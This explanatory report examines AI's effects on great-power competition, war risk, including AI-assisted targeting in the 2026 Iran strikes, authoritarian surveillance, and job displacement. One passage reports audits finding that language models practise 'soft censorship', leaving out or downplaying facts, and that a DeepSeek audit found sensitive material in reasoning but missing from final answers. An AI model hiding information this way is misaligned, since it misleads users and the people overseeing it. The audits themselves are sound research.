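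In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. He argued that military power depends on how well armed forces adopt a technology, which may require new training, doctrine and organisation. The country that invents a technology can therefore lose its advantage. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of it in the Second World War. Horowitz also expected civilian AI to spread quickly between countries, while systems built only for military use might give their owners a longer lead.

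In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through its whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine production across many industries. It did so partly by training many engineers with ordinary skills. Japan later led in parts of electronics but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

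Horowitz and Ding would differ over a state that put AI into its drones and command posts but not its factories. It might gain a military advantage on Horowitz's account, while Ding would expect its power to fade. Both give reasons to doubt that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the others. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon" rather than the sprint many national security officials imagine.

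If power comes from the spread of a technology through the economy, states have less reason to start a preventive war. Bombing one laboratory would not eliminate skills and machinery spread across thousands of firms, and a slow shift in power would leave time to bargain. But Ding's argument rests on a few industrial revolutions, in which people had to learn to use each new technology. AI that could do much of that work itself might spread faster, or allow one country to pull ahead before others had adopted it.

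Experts are divided over how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) surveyed more than 350 foreign policy experts and found that 46 per cent expect this ability to remain with two or three actors, while 54 per cent expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Most respondents leaned clearly one way, with only 10 per cent answering between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

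*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that respondents disagree about whether advanced models will remain expensive. Those who think progress will keep requiring more data and computing power expect high costs to exclude most countries, while others expect new methods to make advanced models cheap. The number of countries able to build these models matters for sabotage deterrence, which would be hard between two states and much harder among dozens.

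Respondents largely agreed that governance would be weak. When asked how coherent they expected it to be, more than 80 per cent gave a score below 50 out of 100, and the median was 29. Three-quarters also expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states. That would complicate the bargaining theory, which usually assumes that a government controls the power it bargains with. The survey records informed opinion about the conditions for rivalry but does not estimate how likely those conditions are to lead to war.

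### Smaller wars and the strikes on Iran

A smaller war could also grow into a great-power war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Its model multiplies the number of conflicts by three probabilities: that great powers join on opposing sides, that the conflict then escalates, and that attempts to calm it fail.

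The chance that diplomacy fails in a crisis can make a large difference. If great powers joined one conflict in ten, and one in ten of those escalated, 61 conflicts would produce an average of 0.61 dangerous crises. If diplomacy failed in 1 per cent of such crises, the expected number of great-power wars would be about 0.006. If faster weapons and false information raised the failure rate to 5 per cent, it would be about 0.03. These probabilities are invented to illustrate how AI could make war several times more likely without causing any new disputes. Better monitoring and communication could make war less likely.

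The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 shows how quickly armed forces can already use AI to select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages more than one every 90 seconds, but many people can work at once, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target.

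One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to *Newsweek*, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (*Outlook India*, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. People can make the same mistake with an old map, so the deaths alone do not show that AI was responsible.

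The role of Anthropic's model Claude is also unclear. Segal writes that it was supporting US operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Maven was said to be running Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike.

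The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began. If a similar mistaken strike hit a nuclear power's command post, that country's leaders might have only minutes to decide whether it was deliberate.

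## Whether AI has made autocracies more durable

Nicholas Wright thought AI could help authoritarian governments keep control and still grow rich. Researchers have since tested parts of this claim, mostly with pre-2022 data on face recognition and internet controls. They have learned much more about protests, arrests and software firms than about whether these technologies keep governments in power.

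### Face recognition and unrest in China

The strongest evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database of news reports to find 9,267 episodes of unrest there between 2014 and 2020, counting protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 firms that make face-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies had signed about 28,000 of these contracts.

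Local police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, security contracts rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But fast-growing cities might have had both more protests and more money for technology, which could explain the link.

To isolate the effect of unrest, the team looked for unrest that arose partly by chance. Weather affects whether people gather in the streets, but on its own it predicted unrest poorly. The team combined local weather with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, since a thunderstorm should matter more when people are protesting in other cities. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. A one-standard-deviation rise in predicted unrest led to a rise of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations in security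 contracts.

This method, which economists call instrumental variables, works only if the weather affects police purchases solely through unrest. Storms can also damage the local economy, but adjusting for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result. The size of the effect is less certain because it depends on how the algorithm randomly divides the data. The median estimate from 100 divisions was 0.24.

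To test whether the technology worked, Beraja and colleagues examined whether conditions that usually bring unrest brought less of it where police already had more AI. Simply comparing cities with more and less AI would mislead, since police buy it where they have had trouble. One extra standard deviation of AI cut the effect of such conditions by a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them.

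Unlike the weather, AI purchases are not random, so a city that bought more AI may also have recruited informants or paid off protesters, and either could explain the result. Beraja and colleagues found that AI that public banks, hospitals and schools bought had no clear effect on unrest, so a general enthusiasm for technology is probably not the explanation. The result also held when they adjusted for police hiring. But the basic estimate is imprecise. Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The contracts are also a rough measure of AI, since some of the firms, such as Hikvision, mainly make hardware.

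The study cannot show that AI kept the Chinese Communist Party in power, because the party ruled throughout the period studied. Beraja and colleagues also left out the few national-scale events, which probably threaten a regime most. They credit AI with part of the state's power to coerce people, but not with most of China's political stability. Fewer local protests could also leave the leadership worse informed if, as some researchers argue, news of local unrest helps Beijing monitor local officials.

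### What police contracts did for AI firms

The second half of *AI-tocracy* bears on Wright's claim about growth. It follows firms that won their first security contract from a prefecture where recent unrest had been above average. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops wanting visual recognition systems. Beraja and colleagues think access to police data may be one reason for the increase, because a firm can use the same data to develop many products.

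To test whether any government contract would have helped as much, the team compared these firms with others that won contracts in the same kind of place from agencies outside the security services. The security contracts still led to almost ten more products. When the team adjusted for the size of the firm and the contract, the gap fell to about four, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That adjustment may remove part of the effect, since larger contracts are one way the police could help a firm. Winners of security contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where few firms export.

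Beraja and colleagues describe a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the AI suppresses unrest, and the money and data from the purchases improve the technology. This loop may limit itself. If unrest drives the purchases, a system that works should reduce demand, unless police keep buying out of habit or fear.

The findings show that repression can stimulate innovation in one favoured industry. But Wright's claim was about income per head in a whole country, which is a very different measure from a count of software products. The team could not tell whether face recognition drew money and talented people away from other fields.

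### Trade in surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021. China made the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI on average than other countries, partly because they are richer. But after accounting for China's sales of other advanced technologies, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI, while American exports showed no such bias.

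American firms' refusal to sell to repressive governments may be one reason, but only three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced such restrictions. A weaker version of the Chinese pattern also existed before the first of these restrictions in 2018.

Autocracies and weak democracies tended to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Each additional standard deviation of unrest raised the chance of a purchase that year by 7 to 10 percentage points, with no similar rise in the years before or after. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but imports of most other advanced Chinese technology did not. Foreign governments therefore seem to buy surveillance AI in response to unrest, as Chinese police do.

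Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest saw larger falls in the quality of their elections between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The measure of election quality includes whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. Mature democracies that bought the technology saw no clear decline.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused the decline. A ruler who wants more control may buy cameras and rig elections at the same time, and could do either without the other. Imports from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. This suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than where the technology comes from.

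The paper also compares regimes directly. Of 21 countries that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, against five of the 23 that imported little. If imports made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big in this direction about 11 per cent of the time. The heavy importers may also have already had the most determined autocrats.

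### Whether digitally repressive regimes last longer

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright, 2020) compares the survival of dictatorships more systematically. It covers 2001 to 2017, when 41 regimes fell. Its index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of six practices, including internet filtering, social media monitoring and shutdowns.

More repressive regimes seemed to last longer. A one-unit difference on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the risk of collapse by about 1.3 percentage points a year, from an average of 3.7 per cent. If that difference lasted a decade, a regime's chance of surviving those ten years would rise from 69 to 78 per cent.

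But this compares different countries, and China differs from Haiti in many ways besides its internet controls. When Frantz and colleagues tested whether a regime became safer after increasing its own digital repression, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. This test is better evidence about cause because it removes permanent differences between countries, though regimes fall so rarely that a change in their risk is hard to detect. The difference between countries also lost its statistical significance when the researchers used two other standard methods.

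*The Digital Dictators* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the same three scholars, was more confident, saying that new technologies gave rulers methods that "rival, if not improve on, the Stasi's tactics". Their data better support a narrower claim about protest. When a regime raised its digital repression by one unit, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent. Protests have become one of the main causes of regime collapse, so it is reasonable to infer that fewer of them should eventually help rulers survive, but the study did not detect this effect.

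The index also measures much more than AI. A government can shut down the internet without any AI, and Eritrea and Tajikistan scored higher than their technical ability would suggest. The ratings come from the Digital Society Project, whose network of more than 4,000 scholars may have trouble judging secret monitoring. High scores do not guarantee survival either. The Tunisian regime that fell in 2011 had the third-highest average of any dictatorship in the study, above China's.

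Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, found that some technologically advanced autocracies rarely use covert repression, while some much less advanced ones use it considerably more. Studies that compare adopters with non-adopters therefore need to record how governments use the technology as well as what they own.

### Arrests, violence and public spending

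Surveillance could change how autocrats rule even if it does not keep them in office longer. Rulers who can't identify their opponents may spend money on everyone to prevent unrest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argued that digital surveillance lets rulers arrest the most radical opponents and spend less on the rest of the population.

Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that introduced surveillance systems at different times, using difference-in-differences. Suppose arrests rise from 10 to 16 in counties that introduce surveillance and from 10 to 12 in counties that don't. The estimated effect is four arrests, because two of the six additional arrests would probably have happened anyway. In Xu's data, surveillance led to more spending on public security, more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods.

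The method assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have followed the same path. That assumption may be wrong if officials installed surveillance first where they were already planning a crackdown. The results also show that the state changed how it treats people, but not that it became more stable. Arrests may remove the organisers of a revolt, but worse public services could give other people a reason to join one.

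Frantz and colleagues likewise found that digital repression does not replace violence. Torture and political killings increased along with it, probably because better information makes it easier to choose victims. In partial contrast, *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The two findings are compatible, because a police force can shrink its street patrols and still become more dangerous to the people it has identified.

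### Why control may be weaker than it looks

Surveillance may become less effective over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and learn how much they can get away with. If so, a study done soon after cameras are installed would overstate their long-term effect.

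A study's findings also depend on which technology it measures. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes inconsistent findings about surveillance and protest in China partly to treating all surveillance as one thing. Visible cameras encourage people to restrain themselves or move out of view, while algorithms help the police identify people and intervene. This fits the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras reduce unrest only in combination with AI.

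Public acceptance may be fragile too. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, write that autocracies hide much of their digital control from the public and use propaganda to make it seem normal. People who appear to accept surveillance may not know how the state uses it, and a scandal like the misuse of health codes in Henan in 2022 could change their minds.

Steven Feldstein argued in 2019 that AI was helping autocrats, but he now gives more weight to their opponents. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment introduction to ten essays, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that 91 countries had above-average digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021. They have no doubt that AI is a big factor. But the average repression score rose only from 0.12 to 0.16, and they do not test what caused the rise.

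They also describe three governments that lost power. In Hungary, evidence of corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced leaders from office. Bangladesh's government fell even though Frantz and colleagues had earlier placed it among the 15 most digitally repressive dictatorships.

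These examples do not establish that AI helps opponents as much as rulers. Feldstein and Joshi mostly credit phones, social media and independent reporting, which had already helped to bring down governments in 2011. Hungary also still held elections that an incumbent could lose. The cases show that digital repression can fail when enough people are angry, but they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds.

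### Language models and their use in democracies

Most of these data predate the widespread use of language models, which may have made surveillance more effective. Feldstein and Joshi argue that the falling cost of running advanced models lets even poorer governments search private messages, bank records and location data. Because police publish little about this work and anyone can question a chatbot, researchers have mostly studied censorship in the models themselves.

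In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, using all six official UN languages. They distinguished "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it leaves out or plays down important facts. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. Models usually relied on one kind of censorship rather than both.

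Soft censorship may be more useful to a government than outright refusal because users are less likely to notice it and look for the information elsewhere. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found that sensitive material often appeared in the model's written reasoning but was missing from its final answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift in Chinese models that interpret pictures, from refusing to answer towards answering in terms that suit the state.

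These audits measure what models write, not what readers come to believe. A better test would randomly assign people different models for several months, then compare what they know and whether they trust the government.

Democracies also use AI in ways that could help a government escape accountability. Sania and colleagues compared the systems in Xinjiang and Moscow with four in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel, including American number-plate readers and British police vans with live face recognition. They found that democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak legal limits and human overseers who fail to check the machine's output. They had expected these features to vary greatly with the type of government.

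The six cases are evidence of what the systems make possible, but they cannot show how common such abuse is, since there are only six and the researchers chose them partly because public documents were available. Political institutions still seem to make a difference. Up to 2017, according to Frantz and colleagues, democracies used less digital repression than their technical capacity would have allowed, while dictatorships used more. Feldstein and Joshi report that repression scores have since risen in some countries where they were historically low, including the United States and Italy.

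### What would settle the question

Autocracies fall so rarely that it is hard to tell whether AI surveillance makes them more durable by comparing those that adopt it with similar ones that don't. Suppose 3.7 per cent of non-adopters and 2.4 per cent of adopters fell each year, which matches the difference that Frantz and colleagues found between countries. Researchers would need to follow about 300 regimes of each kind for ten years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If AI halved the risk of collapse, they would still need about 135 of each. Frantz and colleagues found only 91 autocratic regimes that lasted more than a year between 2000 and 2017.

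Researchers could learn more from events that are more common than regime collapse and sometimes lead to it. They could record whether protests spread beyond the first city, whether soldiers refuse orders and whether insiders attempt a coup. Coups are a serious gap in surveillance, since a ruler learns little about what generals are planning from face recognition in the street. Researchers would also need to measure face recognition, message analysis and internet shutdowns separately, because a single index could hide the effect of any one of them.

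They also need differences in adoption that rulers did not choose. A foreign supplier's decision to stop selling would create one. If protests then spread further in countries that had depended on that supplier than in similar countries that had bought from others, the technology had probably been suppressing them. But those governments might quickly find another supplier, most likely a Chinese one, and the difference would disappear.

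Another approach would apply the design of *AI-tocracy* to whole countries. A sharp rise in world food prices puts pressure on many autocracies at once, and few of them can control those prices. Researchers could compare countries with similar incomes and dependence on imported food, but different amounts of AI surveillance before prices rose. If AI makes regimes more durable, the shock should cause fewer mass protests and regime collapses in countries that already had more AI surveillance. Because rulers choose how much surveillance to buy, the comparison would also have to account for the strength of their armies and police.

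## Whether AI is displacing workers, in rich and poor countries

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The pattern across industries doesn't look much like displacement by AI. Leisure and hospitality, where language models can do relatively little of the work, lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

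Layoffs are rare too. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. But hiring is also weak, so AI could be reducing employment without many layoffs.

Office work in the United States shows some sign of displacement. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs were projected from the earlier trend but never created. The researchers who made the estimate warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

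### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Exposure measures how far a technology could do the tasks in an occupation. Adoption means firms or workers use it, and displacement means people lose work, or never get it, because a machine does it instead. Forecasts of job losses often start from exposure because it is the easiest of the three to estimate. One widely used set of scores relies on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible work tasks are to language models.

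High exposure to AI doesn't guarantee adoption. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that managers use AI relatively little, although their jobs are highly exposed to it. Estimates of adoption also vary widely. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from a Stanford research institute, cites a government survey in which about 20 per cent of US firms use AI and a household survey in which more than 40 per cent of workers do. The figures differ partly because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people.

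Adoption doesn't guarantee displacement either. Only 5 per cent of firms in the government survey report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI changed how workers spent their time but had not yet changed their employment, hours or earnings. Radiology looks highly exposed to AI, which can already outperform doctors at some of the work, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever.

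An exposure score does not measure how much more of a service customers would buy if it became cheaper, or what new tasks workers would take on. Employment could therefore fall in one occupation and rise in another with the same score.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI may already be reducing employment concerns people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares their employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

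Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, though nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap.

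The gap is widening. It was 15 per cent in July 2025, on the same measure. (The first version of the study, published that August, reported a 13 per cent decline, but it used a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm.)

Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to classify occupations by how people use AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, but employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in those where people use it to help them work.

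Even so, the study found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

### Why a wider survey can miss it

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has mostly found stability in the labour market. Its original study, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), tracked the share of workers in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that also provides the official unemployment rate. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

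Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise either. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The researchers say their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one that is just starting.

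The figures in the payroll study suggest that any displacement has been small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if the entire 19 per cent gap were displacement, it would amount to about 1 per cent of total employment, spread over many occupations and three and a half years. The two studies can therefore both be right.

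They also use different kinds of data. Payroll records are precise about who is employed, but the study's sample of ADP customers over-represents large American firms and exposed occupations, and it cannot follow jobs that move to small new companies outside the sample. Household surveys represent the whole country but include few people of any given age and occupation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Most of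 the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may have distorted the comparison. The evidence that young people's office jobs declined is therefore fairly convincing, but the estimated gap for the whole economy is not.

Government records give some independent support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau paper, uses data that match employers to their employees. After statistical adjustments, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release in the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI. Lower hiring was the main cause.

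Unemployment among new graduates has not risen in the same way. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. It found no significant increase in unemployment. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but had not recently searched for one, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

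This is consistent with the payroll study. If a graduate can't get a job as a programmer and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The graduate still has lower pay and status, which is the kind of loss the labour argument describes, but unemployment figures don't measure it.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Two studies cited by SIEPR find that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two events. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, and a firm that stops expanding hires fewer beginners whether or not it uses AI.

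When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office jobs. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to monetary policy.

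Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall therefore reversed the whole pandemic rise and left relative employment about 17 points below its earlier level. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations makes little difference, so a correction in the technology sector cannot explain much of the decline.

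Of the adjustments the study tests, accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result most, halving the estimated decline to 9 points. Employers may have become less keen on young graduates because the pandemic disrupted their schooling, or because AI can do the work that colleges prepare people for. The adjustment removes both effects, so the smaller estimate may understate AI's effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, which suggests a general weakness in the labour market that AI did not cause.

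The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the early part of the decline. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when the model was still unreliable and few firms could have reorganised around it. By 2024 both the models and their use had advanced a lot. The decline has also continued since interest rates peaked, so AI is a more plausible cause of the recent losses than of the early ones.

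Employers' statements are inconclusive evidence of whether AI is displacing workers. More companies now cite AI when they announce layoffs, but SIEPR notes that some may be correcting earlier over-hiring or saving money to invest in AI. Layoff announcements also miss junior positions that companies quietly leave unfilled.

### Call centres and factories abroad

Customer service and software development are among the occupations where employment of young Americans has fallen most. Firms in rich countries often send both kinds of work abroad, so workers in India or the Philippines may face the same pressure. The ADP records cannot show whether they do, because they cover only workers in the United States and would not include jobs lost if an American bank replaced its call centre in Manila with software.

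In one study that SIEPR reviews, an AI assistant made customer support agents 15 per cent more productive on average, and novices about 30 per cent more. A call centre could then handle the same number of calls with 13 per cent fewer agents. But an assistant that helps novices most could make newly trained staff in a poor country more competitive with experienced staff in a rich one. They would lose that advantage if an AI system handled calls without human agents.

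Economists can study how automation affects factory jobs by looking at industrial robots, which spread long before language models. In the World Bank paper *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) compared Mexican local labour markets that depended to different degrees on American industries adopting robots between 2004 and 2014. One more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase over that period, lowered growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. They found no overall effect on wage employment, although manufacturing jobs fell in areas where machines could easily do the work and rose in others.

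*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) covered a longer period, from 1990 to 2015, and found that American robots did reduce employment in the Mexican labour markets most exposed to them. The two papers are good evidence that automation in one country can hurt workers in another, but their results differ on whether the losses outweigh the gains elsewhere. Neither paper measures the effects of modern AI, and Mexico is an unusual case because it borders its main customer and had a trade agreement with it for most of this period.

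### Whether AI widens gaps between countries

Recent international estimates suggest that poor countries initially stand to lose less from language models than rich countries do, but also to gain less. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, covers exposure in 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers. Rich countries are more exposed overall, but the ILO warns in its summary that disruption in developing countries may arrive before productivity gains.

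Unequal access to technology could cause a poor country to lose some of its best office jobs to AI while most of its workers see no benefit. A call centre there already has computers and a fast connection, so its clients can automate the work quickly. A rural clinic where AI could help a nurse may have neither.

Exposure scores are even harder to interpret across borders. An accounts clerk in Denmark may work entirely on a computer, while one in Malawi may keep some records on paper, so giving both the same score would be misleading. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, try to correct this by using a language model to classify 18,797 tasks separately in 124 economies. These classifications allow for local conditions, but they are still a model's estimates of what could happen rather than a record of what firms have done.

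Data on AI use come closer to measuring an effect. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimate that AI now saves labour worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. In developing economies, a small group of professionals accounts for most use, and countries where English is not an official language face an additional obstacle. The estimate converts usage into the monetary value of labour saved. It does not measure job losses, since workers may spend the time saved on something else.

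A difference of this size would not by itself change the ranking of states. If AI raised output by 4 per cent in a rich country and 1 per cent in a poor one, the ratio of their incomes would grow by about 3 per cent. A poor country growing two percentage points a year faster would make that up in about 18 months. The gap would matter much more if AI raised growth in rich countries year after year, or closed the export industries that let poor countries catch up. Both remain projections.

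Access to AI may not be enough to share the gains. SIEPR describes an experiment in which less skilled Kenyan entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits with an AI assistant than without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their business.

### What displacement on a larger scale would look like

In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) defines persistent mass unemployment, the most extreme outcome, as conditions at least as bad as those of 2009 to 2013 that last longer. He doesn't expect this, though he does expect AI to force many workers through unpleasant changes of job. American unemployment, at 4 per cent, is far below that threshold, but a political backlash may not require unemployment that severe.

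Goldman Sachs, according to Lichtenberg, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 per cent of American workers. If those losses were spread evenly over ten years, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the monthly layoff rate, normally about 1 per cent, and few people would notice them in the national figures. If they were concentrated in a two-year recession, layoffs would rise by more than a third. Goldman expects something closer to the recession pattern, because routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator disappeared mostly in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. The low layoffs of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what firms will do in the next recession.

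The clearest sign of larger displacement would be a fall in employment among experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI, with more of them losing jobs they already held. Researchers would need to find this fall at firms that adopted AI but not at similar firms that didn't, and to follow the displaced workers for several years to see whether their earnings recovered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every worker, be updated frequently, and include age and occupation. For poorer countries, researchers would also need to link service exporters to their foreign clients, then check whether contracts and jobs disappeared after those clients adopted AI.

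## Whether displaced workers change politics and foreign policy

Since the early 1990s, factories in western Europe have installed robots much faster in some industries and regions than in others, so researchers can check whether people more exposed to robots voted differently. Their studies are the best evidence that replacing workers with machines affects elections, but the studies predate language models and measure only votes, not what governments did afterwards.

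### Industrial robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They did not measure people's exposure to robots by their current jobs, because someone who lost a good factory job to a robot may now clean restaurants, a job robots can't easily do, and would be counted as unaffected.

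In *We Were the Robots*, an earlier version covering 14 countries, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) measured each person's exposure to robots. They used employment records from the early 1990s to estimate how likely someone of the same age, sex, education and region would have been to work in each occupation before robots spread. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do the occupation, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the growth in the country's stock of robots over the two years before an election.

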